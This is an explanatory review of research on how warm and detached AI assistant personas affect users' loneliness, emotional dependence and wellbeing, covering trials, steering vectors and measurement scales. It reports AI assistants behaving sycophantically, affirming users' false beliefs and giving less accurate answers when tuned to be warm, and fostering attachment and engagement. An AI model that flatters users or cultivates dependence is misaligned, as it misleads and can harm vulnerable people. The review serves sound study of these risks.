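# Measuring how warm and detached AI assistants affect their users over time

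## Warm and detached assistants, and the question of what they do to users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Developers can make the same underlying system sound caring and personal or neutral and formal. Researchers have begun to run experiments and surveys on whether that choice affects users' loneliness, dependence on the assistant and well-being over weeks and months.

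Suppose a user who moved to a new city three weeks ago writes late on a Friday that their flat is very quiet and they have nobody to call. A warm assistant might say that it is sorry the evening feels so empty, that it remembers how nervous they were before the move, and that it always enjoys talking with them, then ask what they miss most. A detached assistant might say that loneliness is common after a move, suggest joining a sports club or calling an old friend, and offer to list local events that weekend.

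Both answers are polite, and either could help. The warm one contains sympathy, a question about feelings and a claim that the assistant enjoys the user's company, while the detached one contains information and an offer of practical help. But the warm answer also draws on memory of earlier conversations and gives no advice. If the user slept better after reading it, nobody could tell whether the sympathy, the memory or the absence of advice was responsible.

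An assistant's persona is the consistent way it speaks and presents itself, whether that comes from written instructions, training or direct changes to the model's internal activity. A warm persona expresses care, closeness and personal interest in the user. A detached persona is polite and useful but impersonal, and does not claim feelings or friendship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a more specific term, "relationship-seeking", for behaviour that builds a bond through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Its four-week British trial, run from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how relationship-seeking an assistant was.

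An assistant can be warm without seeking a relationship with the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a model answer to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. In it, ChatGPT says it is glad the user enjoys the conversation, then adds that they deserve connection with other people too. The reply has the tone of the warm answer to the newcomer but, like the detached answer, directs the user toward other people.

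### What products bundle with warmth

The trait most easily mistaken for warmth is sycophancy, which means affirming the user's views or choices whether or not they deserve it. If the newcomer announces a plan to quit the new job tomorrow with nothing else lined up, a warm assistant can sympathise and still ask how they will pay the rent. A detached assistant can be sycophantic without any warmth by approving the plan in one flat sentence. Wording alone is a poor guide to sycophancy because, according to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), validation and sympathetic paraphrase appear both in good support and in replies that leave a bad assumption unchallenged. A judge therefore has to check whether the agreement was warranted.

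Warmth and inaccuracy are distinct but tend to occur together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer answers, then asked them factual and medical questions. Wrong answers became about 7 percentage points more common on average. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap also widened when the user expressed sadness. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the retraining, caused the extra errors. If a study finds that a warm assistant harms users, the harm may therefore come from bad advice rather than from the warmth itself.

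Sycophancy is also most common around some of the subjects where people want warmth. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships.

Human-likeness is separate from warmth. An assistant can be kind while stating plainly that it is software, and a character with a name, a face and a life story can be curt. Commercial companion products usually combine the two. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and listed the features that recur in prominent products: a name, avatar or voice, memory across sessions, emotional mirroring and validation, personalisation, and a framing as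 friend or partner. Comparing such a product with a plain assistant varies all these features at once.

Memory and voice are easier to separate from warmth. Kirk and colleagues switched memory on or off independently of warmth, and even participants whose assistant had no memory rated the warmer versions as more personalised, so warmth alone gave an impression of being known. For voice, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the other two. An expressive voice is at most one part of a warm persona, so we can infer little from this result about the effects of warm wording.

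### How many people use assistants this way

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were much more common (68%) than products designed for companionship (5%), so the persona of an ordinary assistant matters at least as much for this kind of use as that of a companion app.

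American figures are lower, partly because the question was narrower. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share who get emotional support from chatbots is higher among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

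Emotional use looks much rarer in counts of messages than in surveys. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about a million messages that adults sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Both results can be right, because someone who asks for help with spreadsheets all week and writes about a break-up on Sunday counts as an emotional user in a survey, even though few of their messages are emotional. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is still about 50 million messages a day.

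Strong attachment is even rarer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues give for July 2025. The estimate depends on the threshold OpenAI's classifier uses, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially.

### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

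Loneliness is the felt gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want, so a person can be lonely at a crowded party. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA scale, a questionnaire about experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out. Emotional dependence is feeling a need for the assistant and distress at being without it. Kirk and colleagues approached it by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going emotionally and socially over weeks, which a good mood after one chat does not show.

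The three outcomes need not move together. The newcomer might talk to a warm assistant every night, feel less lonely at bedtime, grow uneasy whenever the service is down, and be no happier by spring. Another user might rely on the assistant heavily for a month, then make friends and forget about it. Psychologists draw a related distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again; people sometimes go on wanting what they enjoy less and less. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than conversations on impersonal topics but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence, so measuring only one of the two would have given a one-sided result.

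### Reading the results

A randomised trial assigns each person a version by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, so a later difference between them comes from the version or from luck. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), for example, 306 people gave up AI for two weeks while 319 kept using it, and loneliness fell more among those who gave it up.

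In an observational study, researchers record what people do but don't intervene. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of AI companions at two points in time. Those who used the companions more intensely spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. The chats may have reduced their social contact. It is just as possible that people whose social lives were shrinking turned to the chats, or that a third event, such as a divorce, caused both the shrinking social life and the heavier use, which statisticians call confounding.

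Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert a difference into a standardised effect, written d or SD:

d = (average in the warm group − average in the detached group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If the SD of loneliness scores is about 5 points and the warm group ends up 1 point lower than the detached group, the effect is about −0.2 SD.

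No study measures such an effect exactly. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. In the British trial, the warmer versions changed social health, a score combining loneliness and social ties, by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. They are hard to reconcile with an effect of half a standard deviation in either direction, which may be more useful for a developer to know.

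### The rival predictions

Optimists predict that warmth comforts people, and decent evidence supports this over short periods. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), experiments have found that talking with AI companions temporarily relieves loneliness, both immediately and over a week. The relief exceeded that from watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and matched that from talking to a human stranger. People apparently felt less lonely because they felt heard. Optimists could also argue that a person who has admitted something shameful to an assistant may find it easier to tell a friend, and that a shy person may get some practice at conversation. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from a finding that people feel better after a chat. Li and colleagues judge that evidence for a lasting reduction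 in loneliness from open-ended companion systems is still emerging.

The pessimistic prediction starts from the same comfort. If an evening with the assistant eases loneliness, the newcomer has less reason to go to the sports club, where people are awkward and may not be friendly. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaces human contact and deepens loneliness, particularly among people who already had little support. The deactivation trial fits this account, since people who gave up AI socialised more. But they gave up every kind of AI, so the result can't be attributed to warmth.

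Another worry, besides displacement, is that warmth makes users want something it does not satisfy. There were signs of this in the British trial, where users' sadness at parting rose over the month while their enjoyment of the warmer versions declined. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), an analysis of a 28-day ChatGPT trial, likewise found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it.

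The assistant's persona may make no difference outside the chat. Loneliness after a move depends on friends, work and neighbours, and ten minutes a day with a pleasant program may be too little to matter. Most users' own impressions are consistent with this. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 45% said chatbots had not changed their loneliness, 10% reported an improvement, 5% reported a worsening, and 40% had never used one. People are more pessimistic about chatbots' effect on others. Respondents in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) were more likely to say that chatbots hurt those who use them for support than that they help. Neither poll can establish the actual effect, because people cannot observe how lonely they would have been without the chatbot.

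Detachment also carries risks, so it is not a safe default. If relief comes from feeling heard, a distressed person who is given a list of local clubs may feel dismissed. Anthropic found that some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In the British trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

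These predictions can all be true, for different people or at different times. Comfort in the first week could be followed by displacement in the sixth month. An average across all users could also miss a serious effect on a few. The OpenAI and MIT researchers found that even among heavy users, highly emotional use was concentrated in a small group, and they warned that its effects could go unnoticed in platform-wide figures.

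### Why developers need the answer

Developers adjust a model's manner in the later stages of training, largely by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Those ratings typically come from single, short exchanges, so they would not reflect any dependence or displacement that builds up over months. Kirk and colleagues argue that this favours behaviour with immediate appeal, and they found that first impressions can mislead. The warmer versions were rated 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend fits their explanation, although companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

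Companies have started to test for some of this before release. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It scored a new version of GPT-5 at 97% compliance on difficult conversations of this type, up from 50% for the previous version. Such a test measures how well the model's replies match the company's idea of a good answer. Only a study of users can establish whether they are less lonely three months later.

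## Building two versions that differ only in warmth

A study of users needs at least two versions of an assistant, and any effect it finds could come from any of the differences between them. Developers can make an assistant warmer or cooler by writing instructions, changing the voice or device that delivers the answers, retraining the model on rewritten answers, or altering the model's internal activity while it runs. These methods differ in how precisely they control warmth, how easily users can undo the setting through conversation, and what else they change.

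### Instructions, delivery and retraining

The easiest method is to use a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to tell the assistant to talk like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we". To get degrees of warmth, a researcher has to write several such prompts and cannot be sure that the steps between them are even.

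In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts, ranging from one that avoids emotional language to one that puts emotional connection first. As the prompts got warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on school maths problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. With the warm prompt from the earlier study, however, a small Llama model's maths score rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the longer text led it to reason in steps, while its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. Researchers therefore have to measure a prompt's side effects on the model that participants will use.

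Delivery can add warmth without any change in wording. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared a neutral voice with an engaging one, and *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compared devices. Participants gave a tablet an average warmth rating of 2.74, compared with 3.52 for a robot and 3.57 for a smart speaker. They also found the tablet less human-like, so changing the device alters both warmth and human-likeness. Voices and devices come in a few fixed options rather than on a continuous scale. Users can't change the device through conversation, but they can still ask the assistant to be more formal.

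Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the result. Researchers can adjust warmth by changing the number of passes through the examples, but warmth rose steeply over the first two passes and then levelled off, so this method gives few distinct levels. A fine-tuned model still follows instructions, so a user who asks for a different tone may well get it. A study that relies on fine-tuning should test for this beforehand.

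### The steering vector, step by step

Kirk and colleagues wanted to adjust warmth in finer steps, using a setting that participants could not change. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the vector points in the right direction, the model's answers become warmer even though the text contains no instruction to be warm.

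To find that direction, the team had three language models write 5,510 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding answer to the same message, like the two replies to the lonely newcomer in the previous section. Another model graded the cases for coherence, relevance and realism, and the team kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. They split longer conversations at every reply so that the vector would learn to produce a warm answer even after a cold start to the conversation, and a cold answer even after a warm one. This gave 16,141 examples, of which they set aside 245 for testing.

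The team then searched for the vector v that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss(v) = −E[ log σ( dβ × ( log [P_dv(w) / P(w)] − log [P_dv(c) / P(c)] ) ) ]

Here w is the warm answer and c is the cold one. P is the probability that the original model gives to an answer, and P_dv is the probability after adding d times v to the activations, where d is randomly chosen to be +1 or −1. The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model can differ from the original. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all examples.

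The first ratio measures how much more likely the vector makes the warm answer, and the second measures the same for the cold answer. The loss falls as the warm answer becomes more likely relative to the cold one when d is +1, and as the opposite happens when d is −1 and the vector is subtracted. Training on both cases produces a single vector that works in both directions.

Before training, v is zero, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. For example, suppose that adding v doubles the probability of the warm answer and halves that of the cold one. The difference of the logarithms is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Multiplying this by 0.1 and applying σ gives about 0.535, so the loss drops to −log 0.535, or about 0.626.

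Researchers multiply the vector v by a number λ and add the result to the model's activations as it runs. Setting λ = +1 adds one full copy of the vector, λ = −1 subtracts one, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The British trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The layer matters because early layers mostly process low-level features of the text, while late layers are close to the final choice of words. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model whose internals anyone can modify, and tried them at a range of layers. Intermediate layers worked best. They used 1.2 million automated scores to choose the vector that best combined a strong effect on relationship-seeking with little loss of coherence. This vector acts at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

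### How well the dial works

To compare steering with instructions, the team wrote prompts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that described matching levels of relationship-seeking. An automated grader scored the answers from 1 to 10. Each unit of λ raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, compared with 0.78 for the equivalent step in GPT-4o's instructions and 1.83 for Claude's. The steered model scored about 0.2 points lower on coherence than the other two. Since Claude's increase was fairly close to the steered model's, and both instructed models date from 2024 or early 2025, a lab with a newer model may get adequate control from prompts alone.

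The stronger argument for steering is that users cannot easily undo it. The researchers simulated users who asked for another manner halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the assistant to act more like a tool. The instructed models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale, and the steered model by less than 0.25. This test used λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the trial. Steering at ±1 is probably also hard to undo, but this test does not show it. Llama without the vector changed as easily as the instructed models, so a participant at λ = 0 could have made the assistant warmer by asking. The main analysis therefore compares the positive settings with the negative ones.

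A separate study checked whether people noticed the difference. Each of 297 participants read and rated three prepared conversations, one at a negative, one at a zero and one at a positive λ, then held a live conversation at a random setting. They also ranked sets of four answers. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend.

But the relationship-seeking score averages six scales, including cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. The paired training answers also differed in humour, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure. The vector therefore gives precise control over a group of traits, not over warmth alone. A lab that wants to vary only kindness would have to write new pairs in which both answers come from an assistant that openly presents itself as software.

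Steering also requires access to a model's internals. Companies have this access for their own models, but outside researchers can steer only open ones. Kirk and colleagues note that the model they used was far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Where real products fall on the scale

A warmth setting is hard to interpret without knowing how warm ordinary assistants are. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models' answers to 100 prompts and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model of 2025 matched the steered Llama at λ of about 0.28, roughly halfway between the trial's unsteered and moderately warm settings. The trial's warmest setting was therefore much warmer than a typical product of that year.

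Newer measurements use other scales. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. These users increasingly treated the assistant as a person, a loved one and a substitute for their own judgement. The researchers tested eight models available in April 2026. Six encouraged the attachment significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in a matched ordinary conversation. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size.

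In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), all eight models tested scored higher than human supporters on behaviour that keeps the user engaged, whether the user's disclosures grew deeper, grew shallower, or did first one and then the other. We can't tell from either benchmark whether the rise of 0.95 points a year continued. Kirk and colleagues have published their code and data, so a lab could find out for its own model by scoring it on the original prompts.

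### Sycophancy and error come with the warmth

The main flaw in comparisons of warm and cold assistants is that the warm one usually agrees more and makes more errors. For example, the British steering vector left scores on most of the 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's for λ between −1 and 1, but it raised the average sycophancy score from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. If the score rose evenly with λ, the coldest and warmest versions in the trial would differ by about 34 percentage points. A participant who grew attached to the warm version may have been responding to its kindness, its agreement or both.

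The fullest evidence on how this happens comes from the fine-tuning experiments described above. The final version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. On average, errors rose by about 60% relative to the original rates. The gap between warm and original models reached 11.9 points when the user sounded sad.

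Several controls make a general loss of ability an unlikely explanation for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Giving models the warm instructions without retraining them produced a similar but weaker and less consistent pattern.

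The most informative control was the comparison with models trained to be cold. The final version added GPT-4o to the two models already in this comparison. After cold training, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested.

The two versions may still differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions for the warm rewriting were to include reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, and those for the cold rewriting were to remove all three. Some of the added sycophancy may come from training on thousands of examples of validation, and training for warmth in a different way might produce less of it.

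Shi and colleagues object that the experiment also needed a control model trained on the same kind of conversations with the tone unchanged. They trained three small models this way, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell by 9 points with both the original and the warm wording. DeepSeek's trivia score fell by 14 points with the original wording and 5 with the warm wording. They conclude that the mismatch between chat data and factual tests causes most of the decline in scores.

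That is a fair warning about small models, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. On trivia, the other two models lost about 4 points more with warm wording than with the original wording. Shi and colleagues also used roughly ten times as much training data, and they trained only models of about the size that had lost general ability in the *Nature* study. Damage from retraining alone would not explain why cold training barely harmed the larger models. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also couldn't reveal much, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that depend on the model and the amount of training. Anyone who builds a warm version by fine-tuning should also train a version on the unaltered answers.

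Warmth and sycophancy often go together, but not in every model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters of varying agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. One, GPT-OSS 20B, showed a moderate tendency in the opposite direction.

### Separating warmth from agreement

One remedy is to fix the tone and vary only the agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did this in a series of studies that included a three-week trial. The sycophantic and neutral versions used the same GPT-4o model and identical instructions on tone, formatting and style. The model tends to affirm users even when it is not instructed to agree, so the researchers passed each neutral answer through it a second time to remove any remaining affirmation. They also chose topics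 in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because an honest assistant and a sycophantic one would both approve of a sensible plan.

Even with equal instructions, participants rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support after one conversation. People seem to experience agreement itself as caring. This limits how far any design can separate agreement from caring in users' minds, although it can still separate them in the assistant's behavior.

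The opposite approach keeps the conclusion the same and varies the tone. For each of 50 prompts, *FIGS* (2026) pairs two replies with the same warm opening sentence, the same reasoning and a similar length. One reaches the warranted conclusion, and the other simply endorses the user's view. A lab could adapt this design by giving both replies the same conclusion and one of them a neutral opening, so that the pair would differ only in warmth.

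A two-by-two design does both at once. For the newcomer's plan to quit the new job, it gives four replies:

| | Candid | Affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | I'm so sorry the job is making you this unhappy. I'd wait, though, because without another offer you could struggle with the rent. | I'm so sorry the job is making you this unhappy. Quitting tomorrow is the right decision, and another offer will come. |
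| Detached | Waiting is advisable. Without another offer, paying the rent could become difficult. | Quitting tomorrow is the right decision. Another offer will come. |

Let W be 1 for a warm version and 0 for a detached one, and let S be 1 for an affirming version and 0 for a candid one. The average outcome in each group is then

outcome = a + bW + cS + eWS

where b is the effect of warmth in a candid assistant, c is the effect of affirmation in a detached one, and e is whatever the combination adds. A study that compares only a warm, affirming product with a detached, candid one estimates b + c + e and cannot take the sum apart. If warmth lowered loneliness by one point and affirmation raised it by one, with e at zero, that study would find no difference and might conclude that persona doesn't matter.

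*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) crossed warmth and competence in the same way, with three levels of each. Raising warmth from the lowest to the highest level increased felt closeness by 0.76 points, and the same step in competence increased it by 0.41. The two did not interact significantly. Since people feel closer to a competent assistant, a study could underestimate the effect of warmth if its warm version makes more mistakes.

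The warm, candid version is the hardest of the four to build. Shi and colleagues tried prompts that explicitly guarded against sycophancy, but even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini was sycophantic 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Larger models may do better. For open models, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of early-layer components that carry the user's stated opinion forward. Disabling them substantially reduced sycophantic agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact. A lab could try combining this with a warmth vector, though the two might interfere with each other.

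Removing agreement may also leave flattery behind, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats the two as separate behaviours. If a second editing pass is needed, all four versions should go through it so that the editing doesn't add another difference between them.

### Checking the versions before and during the trial

A manipulation check tests whether participants experienced the versions as different in the intended way and in no other. Kirk and colleagues did this with human ratings before their trial. The three-week sycophancy trial combined automated tests beforehand, a language model's scoring of sampled conversations and participants' own ratings. A thorough set of checks would cover the following:

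- **Perceived warmth.** Participants who don't know which version they have should rate it from cold to warm after live conversations, both in the first week and in the last. A gap that closes over the month means that the later results no longer concern warmth. Automated warmth scores are a weak substitute. SocioT Warmth, the measure used in the fine-tuning study, agreed with human judgements of which reply was more empathetic in only 31% of Shi and colleagues' pairs, against 78% for GPT-4o. Empathy is not quite the same thing as warmth, but that is still a poor result.
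- **Other impressions.** Ratings of competence, clarity, human-likeness and memory should match across versions. Some spillover is likely, as when warmth alone made the assistants in the British trial seem more personalised. A large gap in competence or human-likeness means that the comparison is contaminated.
- **Accuracy under emotion.** Standard knowledge tests miss the problem, as the fine-tuning study showed. The test questions should include some from users who sound sad, some from users who state a false belief and some from users who do both.
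- **Agreement.** The score should depend on whether the verdict was warranted. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined replies that told people they were in the wrong, and even there a common sycophancy score rose with openness to the other person's view (a correlation of 0.64). Such a score can mistake kind disagreement for sycophancy. Matched pairs like those in *FIGS* will show whether a measure makes this mistake.
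- **Content.** Researchers should count words, questions, pieces of advice, refusals and suggestions to contact other people. If the detached version recommends a sports club twice as often, a difference in loneliness may come from the recommendation.
- **Stability.** Testers should ask each version to change its manner and should hold long conversations with it, because some models in *Beyond Small Talk* remained altered after the user's disclosures had become shallower again. During the trial, the logs will show how many participants asked for another tone and whether they got it.
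- **The graders.** Singh and colleagues had two language models score the same 800 conversations. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which would normally pass as good agreement, yet the two graders led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. A manipulation check should therefore use at least two automated graders and a sample of human ratings, and should compare their verdicts on the difference between versions as well as their rankings of individual conversations.

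## Choosing outcomes, and what self-reports can and cannot show

A study also needs outcome measures that can detect the effects of warmth. Questionnaires are cheap and suit large groups, and researchers have to ask people about loneliness because it is a feeling. But a warm assistant may change how people answer as well as how they feel. Records of behaviour and conversations avoid some of these errors but introduce others.

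### Loneliness, social contact and mood

Kirk and colleagues gave participants four short questionnaires before and after their trial. All four come from research on people's ordinary lives and predate chatbots like ChatGPT.

| Questionnaire | Sample item, paraphrased | Scoring | Period covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA-8 (loneliness) | How often do you feel left out? | 8 items from 1 (never) to 4 (often); total 8 to 32, or an average from 1 to 4 | None stated | Unclear whether an assistant counts as company |
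| Lubben-6 (social connectedness) | How many friends could you call on for help? | 6 items from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); total 0 to 30, with a score below 12 suggesting isolation | Partly the past month | Counts people, not time spent with them |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | How much of the time have you felt cheerful? | 5 items from 0 to 5; the total times 4 gives 0 to 100 | Past two weeks | Has no items on relationships |
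| PHQ-4 (depression and anxiety) | How often have you felt hopeless? | 4 items from 0 to 3; total 0 to 12 | Past two weeks | Many people score near zero |

The UCLA scale doesn't specify whether an AI assistant counts as company, which its developers had no reason to consider. One of its statements is, roughly, that the respondent can find company when they want it. A newcomer with a warm assistant might agree because they are thinking of the assistant, while a newcomer with a detached one would think only of people, so the two would get different scores even if their social lives were the same. Researchers can avoid this by telling respondents to count only people, or by asking the question twice, with and without assistants included.

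Small effects on this scale correspond to very small changes in answers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that loneliness averaged 2.22 on the 1-to-4 scale at the start of the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with a standard deviation of 0.77. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would therefore be 0.077 points, which is about how much the average would move if six in ten participants changed one of their eight answers by one step.

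The Lubben scale changes slowly. Someone who stops going to a sports club but still hears from the same friends every month keeps the same score. The scale describes a participant's circumstances well at the start of a trial, but it may miss four weeks of gradual withdrawal.

The PHQ-4 combines two questions on depression with two on anxiety. The longer PHQ-9 for depression and GAD-7 for anxiety distinguish better between degrees of severity. The PHQ-9 also includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a study that uses it needs someone who can respond quickly to a worrying answer.

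Answers to the four questionnaires overlapped, so Kirk and colleagues combined all 23 items into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. This reduces noise and the number of tests. But the social score mixes felt loneliness with the number of close contacts. If a warm assistant made people feel less lonely while they drifted away from friends, the two changes could cancel out in the score. The trial's near-zero effect on social health does not rule this out, so a new study should report loneliness and close contacts separately.

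### Scales for dependence on a chatbot

Researchers have had only a few years to develop scales for chatbot dependence, and most have borrowed from older ones, including some from research on phones and the internet. The 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts items from smartphone addiction scales and covers preoccupation, loss of control and disruption of daily life. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) reports that the scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that people's scores were consistent from one occasion to the next. That review gives a range of 11 to 55 for items scored from 1 to 4, although 11 such items cannot total more than 44. Fang and colleagues likewise give their problematic-use scale a maximum of 5 in one place and 4 in another. Comparing scores across studies therefore requires checking how many answer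 options each one offered.

Other scales come from research on human relationships. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) took the craving items from a scale of emotional dependence on other people and replaced references to partners with references to AI. Five experts judged the new wording relevant and clear, which suggests that the items make sense but cannot show that high scorers struggle to stop using AI. The weekly attachment items in the British trial also came from relationship research. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about, for example, feeling connected to the assistant or wishing they could consult it between sessions.

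A few scales were designed specifically for AI. The AI Dependence Scale has 22 items, scored from 1 to 5, in four groups: emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. Its emotional items include feeling insecure without AI's help, and its functional items include handing over nearly all one's academic work, according to *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (2026). A trial of warmth should use the emotional and loss-of-control items and exclude the functional ones from the total, because a student who delegates every essay may feel no attachment to the assistant. Some other scales don't allow this separation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that measures based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional with functional dependence.

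*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial by Lakhan (2026), describes two more AI-specific scales. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, tested on 1,333 people, covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, tested on 1,259, covers emotional closeness, respect for the AI and use of it in place of human contact. Loneliness was associated with the items on replacing human contact but not with overall attachment, so a total score alone would have hidden the association most relevant to displacement.

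None of this work has produced an accepted threshold above which a person counts as dependent. The example items above also have no time frame, so a trial should add one, such as the past week.

Most people in ordinary samples score near the bottom of these scales. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week of use. Scores that low have little room to fall, so a trial could easily fail to detect that a version of the assistant reduced dependence. Researchers should report the share of participants with high scores as well as the average.

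### How answers go wrong, and in which group

Errors in self-reports matter most when they differ between groups:

observed difference = true difference + (average error in the warm group − average error in the detached group)

If both groups exaggerate their loneliness by one point, the errors cancel when the groups are compared, but if only the warm group does, the exaggeration will look like an effect of the assistant's warmth.

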